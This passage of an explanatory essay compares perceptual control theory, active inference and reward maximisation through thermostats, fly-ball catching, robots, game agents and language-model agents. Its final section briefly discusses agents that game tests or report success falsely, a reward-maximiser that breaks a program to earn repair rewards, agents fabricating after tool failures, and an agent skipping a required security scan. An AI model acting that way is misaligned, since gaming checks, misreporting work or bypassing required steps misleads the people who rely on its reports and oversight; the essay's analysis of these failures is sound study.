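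The principle therefore has little bearing on loops that leave a small error, like those of Powers's volunteers. Even where it does apply, the model may not be a separate, identifiable part of the system. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) gives an example of a system that adapts perfectly but whose equations look like an integrator's only after a change of variables.

### What a thermostat might believe

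Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The observer chooses which situations count as good, and an agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good situations that it never leaves once it is in one of them. The theorem covers agents that sense only part of their environment, whether they regulate their surroundings or their own bodies. It assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random.

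Suppose the good temperatures are 19, 20 and 21. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21, so the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. When the heater is on, the room is always at 19 or 20, and when it is off, the room is at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore treat "on" as a belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as a belief that it is 20 or 21.

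These beliefs change consistently with the evidence. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the heater is on, the next temperature has to be 20 or 21. If the thermostat then reads 21, it switches to "off", and its new belief is that the temperature is 20 or 21. This is vaguer than the reading justifies, but the definition allows an agent to forget information.

But the observer supplies the beliefs and could choose different ones. The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model. A supporter of either perceptual control theory or active inference could accept Virgo and colleagues' theorem, because it doesn't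 require the agent to calculate anything with its model.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues consider what an agent's behaviour must reveal about the world if the agent can pursue many goals, unlike a thermostat, which has only one. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see all of it and can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of its actions don't change over time. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

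Under these conditions, an experimenter can work out how the world responds to the agent's actions just by watching what it chooses. Suppose a mouse on an icy floor slips 25% of the time when it tries to go right, and the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter lets the mouse choose between two goals. It can start by going left and then has to slip no more than 30 times in 100 attempts to go right, or it can start by going right and then has to slip more than 30 times. A competent mouse will start by going left, since that goal is easier. If the experimenter repeats the test with other numbers in place of 30, the mouse's choice will switch at around 25.

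The theorem limits the error in such estimates. Let *p* be the true probability, *n* the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and δ the largest fraction of the best possible chance of success that it loses. Then

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the mouse handles 101 sub-goals perfectly, the estimate of its 25% figure must be within about 6 percentage points. If it achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to about 9 points. With 10,001 sub-goals and perfect performance, the limit falls to 0.6 points. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates still improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

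*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a success rate of more than half the best possible.

These theorems don't apply to a thermostat. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to reach a goal on its next step needs no such model. They also note that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain it too. But if Romeo could carry out almost any instruction about walls and gates, the theorem implies that his choices would reflect something about how gates behave.

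### Catching a fly ball

In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman suggested how a baseball fielder could catch a ball without working out where it will land, a method now called optical acceleration cancellation. Fielders seem to need a model because they start running long before the ball comes down, and predicting where it will land would mean allowing for its speed, its spin, the wind and air resistance.

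The fielder watches the ball's angle above the horizon. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose there is no air resistance, the ball travels horizontally at speed *v*, and it lands after time *T*. At time *t*, its height is ½gt(T − t), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a fielder standing where the ball will land, its horizontal distance is v(T − t). Dividing the first by the second gives

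tangent = gt / (2v),

so the tangent rises at a constant rate. The table shows the tangent for a ball that lands 80 metres from the batter after four seconds.

| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (too close) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 80 m (right place) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 90 m (too far back) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

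If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, so they should run back. If it rises more and more slowly, the ball will fall short, so they should run forward. The controlled variable is the tangent's acceleration, and its reference value is zero. The fielder who starts at 90 metres can keep it at zero by running in at a steady 2.5 metres a second, and will reach the ball just as it arrives.

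This works even if the ball's path isn't a parabola. When the ball comes down to the fielder's eye level, its height above the eye is zero. A tangent that has been rising steadily can't be zero at that point, so the horizontal distance must also have shrunk to zero, which puts the fielder and the ball in the same place. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) explains that the fielder compensates for departures from a parabola by changing speed. It reports that many studies of catching support the theory, and that no other such mechanism has support for balls hit straight towards the fielder. For balls hit to one side, other researchers have proposed that fielders also keep the ball's bearing constant, or run so that the ball appears to rise in a straight line.

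Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, found that an agent that does predict can run in the same way. Their simulated catcher estimated the ball's position and speed from noisy observations, which were clearest when it looked straight at the ball. The catcher could run faster forwards than backwards. It planned the rest of its run so that it would end up close to the ball, with little uncertainty about the ball's position, and without using too much energy. It then took the first step of that plan and planned again.

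In one simulation, which copied an experiment with people, the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from where it would land. The catcher watched the ball throughout. The tangent rose steadily and the bearing stayed constant to within five degrees, although the catcher's instructions included neither quantity. The rule for straight-line motion also held, about as precisely as it does in people.

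In a further test, the ball was too fast to catch by running backwards or sideways, so the best plan was to turn away, sprint forwards and look back later. The optical rules no longer described the run. A catcher with slow reactions but reliable predictions of the ball's flight ran straight to the landing point. One with poor predictions looked back several times, and missed if its reactions were also slow.

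Belousov and colleagues conclude that optimal control produces the optical rules when the fielder has time to watch the ball. But their catcher used an internal model in every simulation, so the study doesn't show that people need one for an easy catch. A simple feedback loop would move the fielder in much the same way. The long catch is better evidence, because a loop can't control the tangent while the fielder is looking away from the ball. They quote the physicist Peter Brancazio's observation that the best outfielders can turn their backs, run to the landing point and wait there for the ball. He was describing experts and not reporting an experiment, but this skill would be hard to explain without some prediction.

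### The prediction illusion

In *The prediction illusion* (2025), Mansell, Gulrez and Landman argue that an observer can mistake an organism's control of its present perceptions for prediction. For example, a fielder who ends up under the ball may seem to have known where it would land.

A loop can also appear to look ahead if it controls how fast something is changing. Suppose a driver controls the car's distance from the middle of the lane plus its sideways speed multiplied by half a second. If the car is in the middle but drifting right at 40 centimetres a second, this sum is 20 centimetres, so the driver steers left before the car leaves the middle. The driver uses only the present position and speed, but the sum is also where the car would be in half a second if it kept drifting. For predictions as simple as this, controlling a present perception and predicting a future one can be the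 same calculation.

Delay creates a more serious problem for feedback. Suppose a loop must cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in regular waves. Its output changes each second by 2.5 times the error, but it responds to the error from a quarter of a second earlier. That delay is close to the one Sherback and colleagues measured in people steadying a cursor.

| Time for one full wave | Share of the disturbance that remains |
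|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 25% |
| 3 seconds | 90% |
| 1 second | 166% |

The loop corrects well for slow waves, but with one-second waves its corrections come so late that they increase the error. Raising the 2.5 above about 6.3 would make the loop unstable. However, a controller that had learned the rhythm could start each correction early enough to counter the wave.

People do seem to learn rhythms. For example, the person who followed another's finger round a circle carried on briefly after the finger stopped. Powers could say that a higher system was supplying a reference value that moved in a circle. But a system that generates the motion it is tracking is what Wonham means by an internal model, so the hierarchy contains one in this case.

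Losing sight of a target is a harder test, because control should then fail. The review *Visual motion processing and human tracking behavior* (2016) cites research from 1985 onwards on how people's eyes keep following a moving target when it briefly disappears. A loop could do this for a target at constant speed by holding its last output. But in one of the cited studies, Bennett and colleagues (2007) concluded that the eyes can also adjust for the target's acceleration, which a held output would not do.

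People and animals also prepare for things that haven't happened yet. The same review cites experiments by Eileen Kowler and colleagues in which people's eyes began to move before the target did, in a way that depended on the target's earlier motion. Kowler later attributed this to expectation rather than habit. Belousov and colleagues mention a similar result with a bouncing tennis ball, where people anticipated where it would hit the floor. In these cases, the eyes move to prevent an error that doesn't exist yet.

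Conant and Ashby thought that such preparation made error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example was a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. If the cow warmed itself only in response to its blood temperature, its blood would have to cool first. But its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold. This response might be a second feedback loop that controls skin temperature, and it doesn't require the cow to forecast anything. But it depends on a connection between cold skin and making heat, which is useful only because cold air usually cools the blood.

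That explanation doesn't account for the animals that learned to expect an injection of ethanol. They warmed themselves when the cue appeared, although neither their skin nor their blood had cooled. Even if a higher loop controlled some sign of approaching cold, the animals would still have had to learn what the cue signaled. That is knowledge about what happens next, even if it consists of only one link between a cue and its result.

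A driver in a crosswind doesn't need to predict the gusts as long as they can see the road, the gusts change slowly compared with their reactions, and a small error doesn't matter. Their steering must still reflect one fact about the world, which is the direction the car moves when the wheel turns. Countering fast but regular disturbances takes a matching rhythm, and tracking a target that goes out of sight takes some estimate of where it has gone. Romeo needs more than this when he finds a gate locked, because he has to compare the results of routes he hasn't tried. Without a model of the garden, or a habit from earlier visits, he can only try the gates one at a time.

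## Robots and game-playing agents built on the two theories

Researchers who study people or birds have to work out what their subjects are controlling, but anyone who builds a robot decides in advance what it will control. Engineers have built machines based on each theory, and often report that these machines outperform conventional ones. How much of the improvement is due to the theory depends on what the designers built into their own machine and what they gave the conventional one they compared it with.

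### A robot that balances on two wheels

A two-wheeled robot that stands upright will fall over unless its motors keep correcting its balance, which makes it a popular test for controllers. To travel right, it must first roll its wheels slightly to the left so that it leans right.

*Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot* (Johnson, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot controlled by four feedback loops, one above another, in a design adapted from Powers and Kennaway. The top loop compares the position of the robot's upper end with a reference value and sets how fast that end should move. The speed loop sets how far the upper end should lean ahead of the wheels, the lean loop sets the speed of the wheels, and the wheel loop drives the motors. The operator chooses only the top reference value. If the operator moves it to the right, the speed loop sets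 a rightward lean, and the lower loops produce that lean by rolling the wheels left.

The researchers compared this design with a linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. They first simulated a cart with a weight balanced on a rod, and pushed it with a force of 5 newtons for 1.5 seconds. The regulator took nearly six seconds to settle, while the cart hardly moved under the perceptual controller.

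The controllers' settings largely explain this. With its chosen weights, the regulator's force comes to 10 newtons per metre of displacement, so a steady push of 5 newtons would hold the cart half a metre from its target. If the weight on force had been a hundredth as large, the displacement would have been only 5 centimetres. The perceptual controller had no penalty on force. With the cart at rest, an error of one centimetre in the lean set a reference value of 200 metres a second for the wheels, which called for 112 newtons. This controller also had an integrator, which the regulator lacked.

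The hierarchy itself makes less difference than it seems to. Without the integrator and the limit on its output, the four loops would multiply out to a single rule. For small tilts, it is

force = a × (distance from target) + b × (speed) + c × (tilt) + d × (rate of tilting),

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* depend on the gains of the four loops. The regulator uses a rule of the same form with different numbers.

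The team then tested a real robot made from Lego and added a third controller, which used the same kind of sum with hand-tuned numbers. The robot stayed about 2 degrees from upright under perceptual control, but swung by about 5 degrees under each of the other controllers. However, Johnson and colleagues note that another group's well-tuned regulator had limited a similar robot's fluctuations to about 3 degrees.

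The researchers formally tested how the real robot responded to pushes only under perceptual control, because they couldn't repeat exactly the same push for each controller. The robot recovered from pushes that moved it more than 15 centimetres, though it took over 25 seconds to recover from the last one. They report that under the other controllers, the robot began to swing wildly after pushes of similar size.

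The robot also moved to new goal positions 20 and 40 centimetres away, but larger changes to the goal made the motors pull so hard that it fell over. It did not return exactly to its starting point, probably because its wheels had slipped. The robot worked out its position from how far its wheels had turned, so after a slip it could perceive itself to be at the goal when it was not.

Johnson and colleagues tuned both simulated controllers by hand until they saw no further improvement. They acknowledged that, because of this, they could not say definitively which method was better.

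### Atari games without training

Gulrez and Mansell (2022), in *High Performance on Atari Games Using Perceptual Control Architecture Without Training*, say the balancing robot's controller is superior and needs only minimal tuning, a stronger claim than the original paper makes. They built a perceptual controller to play three video games, including Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The controller's top loop keeps the distance between the ball and the paddle at zero. The loops below it control the paddle's direction, its position and the button presses, and each has a gain of 1.

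The table compares its best scores with those that Gulrez and Mansell list for three reward-trained programs.

| Player | Breakout | Pong | Video Pinball | Training (millions of frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual controller | 862 | 21 | 203,261 | 0 |
| DQN | 418.5 | 21 | 42,684 | 10 |
| IQN | 734 | 21 | 698,045 | 200 |
| DreamerV2 | 312 | 20 | 41,860 | 200 |
| Human record | 864 | 21 | 91,862,206 | – |
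| Random play | 2 | −20 | 16,257 | – |

The controller needed no training because its designers had already worked out which quantities it should control and given it an image-processing program that found the ball and the paddle and measured the distance between them. The reward-trained programs had to learn from the pixels that there was a ball and that it mattered. Given the same distance, they would have little to learn in Pong beyond moving the paddle towards the ball.

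The best scores also overstate how well the controller usually played. It played each game 500 times, and Gulrez and Mansell describe it as winning Pong by five or six points, well short of the maximum of 21 in the table. In Video Pinball they let it control only the levers, and it scored less than a third as much as IQN. They argue that its play was more human, since a program can score highly by vibrating the levers very fast.

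The Breakout controller had a more basic limit, because none of its loops perceived the bricks. It was built only to meet the ball, so it could hold its controlled variable at the reference value while the ball kept bouncing along the same path, without coming any closer to clearing the wall. James's filings get stuck against the card in a similar way. This could happen when only one or two bricks remained, and the researchers added random noise to the controller to break the pattern.

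Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, had already identified the gap that the image-processing program filled. Moore wrote that researchers in perceptual control theory tended to treat perception as a fairly simple series of transformations of sensory input and had overlooked generative models, which engineers were using to pick out objects in scenes and separate sounds. Adding such models, as Moore proposed, would bring the theory closer to active inference.

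Neither team used reorganisation, the process Powers proposed for finding new perceptions, though Gulrez and Mansell suggest that it could tune a controller's gains and choose its inputs. A controller that had to learn through reorganisation that the ball matters would test much more of the theory. It would also need training, so its entry in the last column would no longer be zero.

### An agent that learns about objects

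*AXIOM* (2025) describes an active inference agent, also called AXIOM, that starts from pixels. It groups them into objects, sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, and models their movements with a stock of simple patterns such as falling or bouncing. It also learns what tends to happen when two objects come close, including whether a reward follows. When nothing in its stock fits what it sees, it adds a new entry, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant entries.

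To choose an action, the agent simulates up to 512 plans, each 32 steps long. It scores each plan by its predicted reward plus a tenth of its expected information gain, giving slightly less weight to later steps. It is therefore a reward-maximiser with a bonus for gaining information, regardless of the theory behind it.

AXIOM's developers designed ten simple games with single-coloured shapes and compared AXIOM with two other agents, allowing each 10,000 steps of play per game. BBF learns which actions earn rewards without modelling the world, while DreamerV3 learns a world model. The table gives average total rewards over ten runs in five of the games, and higher is better. The third column shows AXIOM without its curiosity-driven exploration.

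| Game | AXIOM | No information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents in six of the ten games and tied for first in two. It came last in the other two, Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as equal or better in every game.

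Curiosity explains little of AXIOM's lead. AXIOM scored higher without the information term in eight of the ten games, though several of the differences were small. In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without curiosity hit a few cars, stopped trying to cross and stayed where it was for the rest of the 10,000 steps, like the agent in the dark room. It got the best score in the table for that game. The developers reasonably expect curiosity to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find, but the results from these games provide no evidence of this.

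Merging entries mattered much more. Without it, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, because what it learned in one part of the screen no longer carried over to the rest. AXIOM also had an advantage over BBF because it started with the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways, which is true of these games. BBF matched AXIOM's performance in Hunt, but only after 100,000 steps.

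The developers perturbed the agents by changing how the games looked halfway through. In one version, squares became circles and triangles, and no agent's performance dropped much. In the other, all the objects and the background changed colour. AXIOM's performance often dropped because it treated the recoloured shapes as new kinds of object, but it recovered quickly as it learned how they behaved. DreamerV3's performance also dropped in some games and then recovered. BBF's performance was unaffected.

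The developers suspect that BBF only looked more robust because it hadn't yet learned enough to have much performance to lose. A drop in performance is a poor measure of robustness when the agents start from different levels.

They also tried helping AXIOM when the colours changed, by telling it to identify objects only by shape. This prevented the drop in games such as Explode, where each kind of object has its own shape, but made no difference in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape. Being able to make this repair easily is an advantage of a model that people can read, but the person who made it knew what had changed.

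These tests changed the link between hidden states and observations but left the rules and the goal the same. They don't show what AXIOM would do if a familiar route were blocked or if something it had been collecting became harmful.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

AXIOM can correct its model as it plays, but an agent that can't may crash even if it plans carefully. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, propose that such an agent plan for the worst case among all possible worlds whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from its model is within a limit, called the radius. For each action, the agent finds the highest free energy that any of these worlds could produce, and it favours the actions for which this figure is lowest.

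Suppose a rover's model gives a short route a 10% chance of a collision. If the radius is 0.1, the true chance could be as high as about 26%, so if only collisions mattered, the rover would choose a longer route with a known 15% chance. With a radius of zero, it would use the 10% estimate unchanged and take the short route.

In the main experiment, a small rover had to reach a goal in a three-by-two-metre arena without hitting obstacles. The researchers trained its model on data in which they had deliberately shifted the rover's recorded positions. A rover that planned for the worst case always reached the goal in simulation, and a physical one also reached it. A rover that treated the same model as fully accurate crashed unless the direct route was clear, even when it planned further ahead.

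This comparison is fairer than most because the two rovers had the same model and goal. The advantage disappeared when the researchers supplied an accurate model, because the rover then reached the goal even with a radius of zero.

Too much caution also caused crashes. When the researchers increased the radius by half, the rover drove into an obstacle. Its model was most reliable near the goal, so once uncertainty about the model outweighed everything else, the rover headed straight for the goal. The designer therefore has to choose a suitable radius, and Shafiei and colleagues leave a method for estimating it to future work.

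They also compared their method with maximum diffusion, a reward-based method that favours varied behaviour. In the head-to-head test, they set maximum diffusion to plan two steps ahead, the setting at which it had done worst, and it succeeded only when the direct route was clear. At its best settings, it reached the goal every time with the same faulty model. The new method's advantage here was that it needed less tuning of this kind.

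In the last test, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to move forward without entering a state from which it couldn't continue. Each method had 30 attempts, with the same learned model and costs.

| Method | Attempts that ended early |
|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | 0% |
| The same method with a radius of zero | 6% |
| Maximum diffusion | 20% |
| Model-predictive path integral control | 23% |

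The first two rows differ by about two attempts out of 30, which could easily be chance. Worst-case planning also earned the highest average reward, which is better evidence in its favour.

Even so, the good results come more from caution than from active inference. The costs in the Ant test were the standard reward with its sign reversed. Shafiei and colleagues show that their method has the same objective as maximum diffusion when the radius is zero and the generative model is suitable. An agent that maximises reward can also prepare for the worst, although they point out that one common way of doing so requires a separate, pessimistic reward.

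In these experiments, the researchers trained the model before the agent started work. *Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for robots that learns both the dynamics of the environment and the rewards.

An agent's model can also leave out what the agent has just done. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares agents that know their past actions with agents that infer them from what they observed. In two navigation tasks, the second group performed about as well as the first. This supports the claim that an active inference agent can manage without a copy of its motor commands, at least in a small environment.

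### What a fair test would look like

The most informative results in this work come from changing only one part of an agent. Removing AXIOM's curiosity or setting the rover's radius to zero, for example, isolates the contribution of a single idea. Comparing AXIOM with BBF is less informative because the two agents differ in almost every way, including their built-in assumptions, learning method and model size.

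Pong would be a good test for comparing a perceptual controller, an active inference agent and a reward-trained program. Researchers could give all three the same measurements of the ball and paddle, the same amount of practice and the same time for tuning, and then halve the paddle's speed halfway through a match. The perceptual controller should cope without learning anything, as long as the paddle can still reach the ball, because it would keep pressing the button until the paddle lined up with the ball. A reward-trained program with a fixed policy might cope just as well if its policy amounted to the same rule, but not if it had learned to press the button for a set time.

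If the researchers reversed the controls instead, the perceptual controller would have to reorganise, like the driver with crossed steering. An active inference agent could recover sooner if its model allowed for reversed controls, and so could a reward-trained program if it had been trained with them. But a perceptual controller with an added reversal detector might recover faster than either. Researchers would have to decide what each agent starts with before choosing the perturbation, or the test would again measure the designers' foresight.

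VERSES, the company behind AXIOM, announced in early 2024 that it aimed to match the best programs on a standard set of Atari games with a tenth of their training data. AXIOM stayed within its limit of 10,000 steps on simpler games made for the purpose, and its developers leave Atari to future work. Its model has between 0.3 and 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. That is impressively small, but the games contain only coloured blocks, and nobody can tell from them how large the model would need to be in a real setting such as a kitchen.

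Reward-trained systems have handled much harder tasks. Shafiei and colleagues mention ones that have raced drones at the level of human champions and controlled the plasma in a fusion experiment. The language models that companies now train partly on reward are larger still, and their tasks are far more complex than a paddle-and-ball game. The robots and game players built on the two theories are good evidence that the theories' methods work on small problems, sometimes with very little data, but they give little indication of which theory would produce the more robust agent at the scale of current AI systems.

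## What the accounts predict about language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It reads its instructions, then works in a feedback loop, taking an action, reading the result and acting again. But nobody sets a reference value inside that loop the way Gulrez and Mansell did when they built their Breakout player. Developers train the model and a customer writes the instructions. It then takes experiments to find out what the resulting agent holds fixed.

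### What such an agent might be holding fixed

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program and supplies some tests. The agent edits the code until every test passes, then reports that it has finished. It may have been aiming for a program that works, as instructed. It may have been controlling something narrower, the message that all the tests have passed. It may have been seeking the programmer's approval, or just repeating a routine that earned reward in training. An observer would see the same edits in each case, just as the fugitive sees the same car in the mirror whether or not its driver is following.

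*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily an observer can mistake an agent's goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. It had learned to go right, although it had been rewarded for reaching the coin. The training runs couldn't have revealed this, since both goals required the same moves. Moving the coin revealed it by serving as a test for the controlled variable.

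### Where its goals come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that this makes the model an unusual kind of active inference agent. Training corresponds to perception, because it reduces the difference between the text the model predicts and the text it receives. The model's outputs correspond to actions, because people carry out plans it writes, other software acts on its text, and some of that text ends up on web pages. On this account, models in 2023 lacked a quick way to perceive the results of their actions. Their outputs could affect the training data of later models, but a new generation came only about once a year.

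Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap by training models on earlier models' outputs, then on conversations with users, and eventually by updating them continuously. They argued that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

Today's agents see the results of their actions within seconds, but only as part of the text they are reading. Kulveit and colleagues count this as a minimal version of the loop. Even with a closed loop, the prediction holds only if training favoured actions that make later text more predictable, because learning to predict text does not by itself lead a model to choose such actions. Companies also train agents on reward for completing tasks, so the reward-maximising account applies to them at least as well.

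A language model's output becomes part of the text it reads next. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a psychiatric delusion in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. Whichever account is right, an agent's past behaviour could therefore affect its idea of what it is supposed to do.

Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these come from outside, even when an agent pursues a goal its developers didn't want. Living things, by contrast, have purposes of their own. Shea thinks AI systems could develop in that direction and sees tiny hints of it already.

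Powers similarly distinguished between a goal set by a knob on a machine and the reference values that arise inside an organism. The source of a goal doesn't affect how well a system resists disturbances, since having a knob doesn't make a thermostat worse at holding a temperature. The source could matter when someone changes the goal, because an organism's inherited needs may conflict with the new one.

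Shea argued in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that engineers will have to give AI agents ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified. An agent without them might control the test result at one moment and the user's approval at the next, with no single goal that it holds fixed throughout.

Powers and Friston were writing about bodies and brains, so all the predictions below about language-model agents are inferences from their theories. Most of the experiments that bear on these predictions were run for other purposes.

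### When someone undoes finished work

Suppose the agent has repaired the program and reported success, and then an automatic process restores the faulty version. A controller would repair the program again because the error has returned, and would do so as often as necessary without finding out why it keeps returning. But the controller must still be monitoring the program, which an agent that stops running after its report cannot do.

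An active inference agent would also repair the program, but the reversal was improbable under its model, so it now has something to learn. If it thinks a colleague and a faulty script are equally likely to be responsible, reading a log that shows which one was would give an information gain of 0.69, the same as Box Y gave the hungry animal. The agent therefore has a reason to read the log even if the answer will never be useful.

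A reward-maximiser's behaviour depends on how it earns the reward. If it was rewarded once, on completion, it has nothing to gain from a second repair. If it is rewarded for every hour that the program works, it should repair the program again, and should read the log if that would help prevent another reversal. If it is rewarded for each repair, it even has a reason to break the program so that it can repair it.

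Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came close to testing this. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of blocks and asked them to build a tower of 15. Once the tower reached a certain height it fell down, and the model could start again or give up. Some models built much higher than others on average. Apart from the Gemini models, they ranked in the same order as on the researchers' general measure of goal-directedness, which is

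(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

For example, a model scores 0.67 if it builds a 17-centimetre tower when random choices would produce one of 15 centimetres and full use of its abilities would produce one of 18. A model that is bad at measuring can therefore still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. The researchers estimate those abilities by testing each part of the task separately.

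The tower's fall doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because it happened before the model had finished. Even a maximiser rewarded once, on completion, would have had a reason to rebuild. Knocking the tower down after the model had declared it complete would be more informative.

In another task, random actions replaced a fifth of the model's actions, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared in the updates as a distraction. A ten-move plan carried out without checking would escape interference only about 11% of the time, so a model had to notice errors and correct them. None did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their plans about as well as when they had only to execute them. All three accounts would predict this of a competent agent.

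### When the usual route closes

If the agent has to deliver a report and its upload tool stops working, perceptual control theory suggests that a higher system would set a different subgoal, such as sending the report by email. If none of the agent's existing control systems works, reorganisation should begin, and the agent's behaviour should start to vary at random.

An active inference agent would try to infer what is wrong. Suppose it starts with a 10% belief that the server is down, in which case every call fails. It expects a working server to fail one call in twenty. One failure raises its belief that the server is down to 69%, and a second raises it to 98%. The agent should soon stop retrying and avoid every other tool on the same server, including ones it hasn't tried, a pattern that random variation would not produce.

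A reward-maximiser that plans would behave in much the same way. One with a trained policy would switch to its next-best response or keep repeating the old one.

In 2025, language models often looked like the agent with a trained policy. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave them problems that required combining functions from a set of more than 4,000. The researchers then made some functions unavailable but ensured that a solution remained. The models could often identify the right function, but they struggled to form backup plans and often failed to try alternatives, even when they had fewer functions to choose from.

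Agents still recover unreliably in some recent tests. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), faults in the connection to the language model cut first-attempt success by up to 50 percentage points on one benchmark. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which places faults at chosen points in a task, finds that an agent's overall success rate doesn't reveal how well it replans.

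*Same Error, Different Recovery* also cites a finding that agents querying databases did about as well with the raw error message as with detailed guidance. Their success depended on detecting the failure and trying again. A simple controller would also need to know only that there was an error, though the result may just mean that the faults were easy to fix.

Sometimes an agent has no other way to reach its goal. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where an agent should retry, cases where it should switch tools, and cases where it should stop and ask for help. A basic feedback loop can't choose to stop, since its output is strongest when nothing is working. It would need a higher system that could withdraw the goal. A maximiser would stop once further attempts were likely to reduce its net reward.

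A successful detour can also skip a required step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that is supposed to scan a file and check its authorisation before uploading it, but the scanner is down. The agent can find another scanner or upload the file unchecked, and the file arrives either way. As in Powers's point about side effects, if the agent controls only whether the file arrives, the missing scan produces no error for it to correct.

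### When information becomes unreliable

A basic controller acts on whatever reading it has. It would take a second reading only if it had another system that controlled something like its own uncertainty. An active inference agent assigns lower precision to an unreliable reading and always has a reason to look again, because information improves its score. A reward-maximiser looks again only if a better decision is likely to be worth the effort. Only the active inference agent has a reason to take a measurement that couldn't change its decision, so offering such a measurement would show the difference most clearly.

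In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would help. If a model measured a 10-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block once each, it would get them in the wrong order 23% of the time. With nine measurements of each, that would fall to about 1%.

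Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its readings were above 10 centimetres, so they must have been wrong, and it built a poor arrangement.

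Curiosity doesn't predict this drop, because a measurement is equally informative in both tasks. A reward-maximiser might need only rough heights to choose its blocks, but most models then chose badly. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would give them a reason to avoid measuring. This is plausible, though an unseen incentive could explain almost any shortfall. Lack of ability wasn't the whole problem, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

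Taking many measurements isn't always a sign of curiosity. Some weaker models got stuck in a loop, repeating the same measurement. Ordinary text prediction is enough to explain this, though the loop also resembles the "dark room" where an agent could minimize surprise, because each line is easy to predict from the last.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but checking is still a weakness in tests from 2026. *When Tools Fail* finds that agents often don't notice when a tool returns false data without an error message. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) traces many failures to poor diagnosis and too little checking of evidence, though longer reasoning seems to help. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) has a good test of whether an agent doubts or trusts a tool's output. It replaces a necessary tool with a decoy and records whether the agent ignores the decoy's output, uses it only to search for other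 tools, or passes it on as if it were correct.

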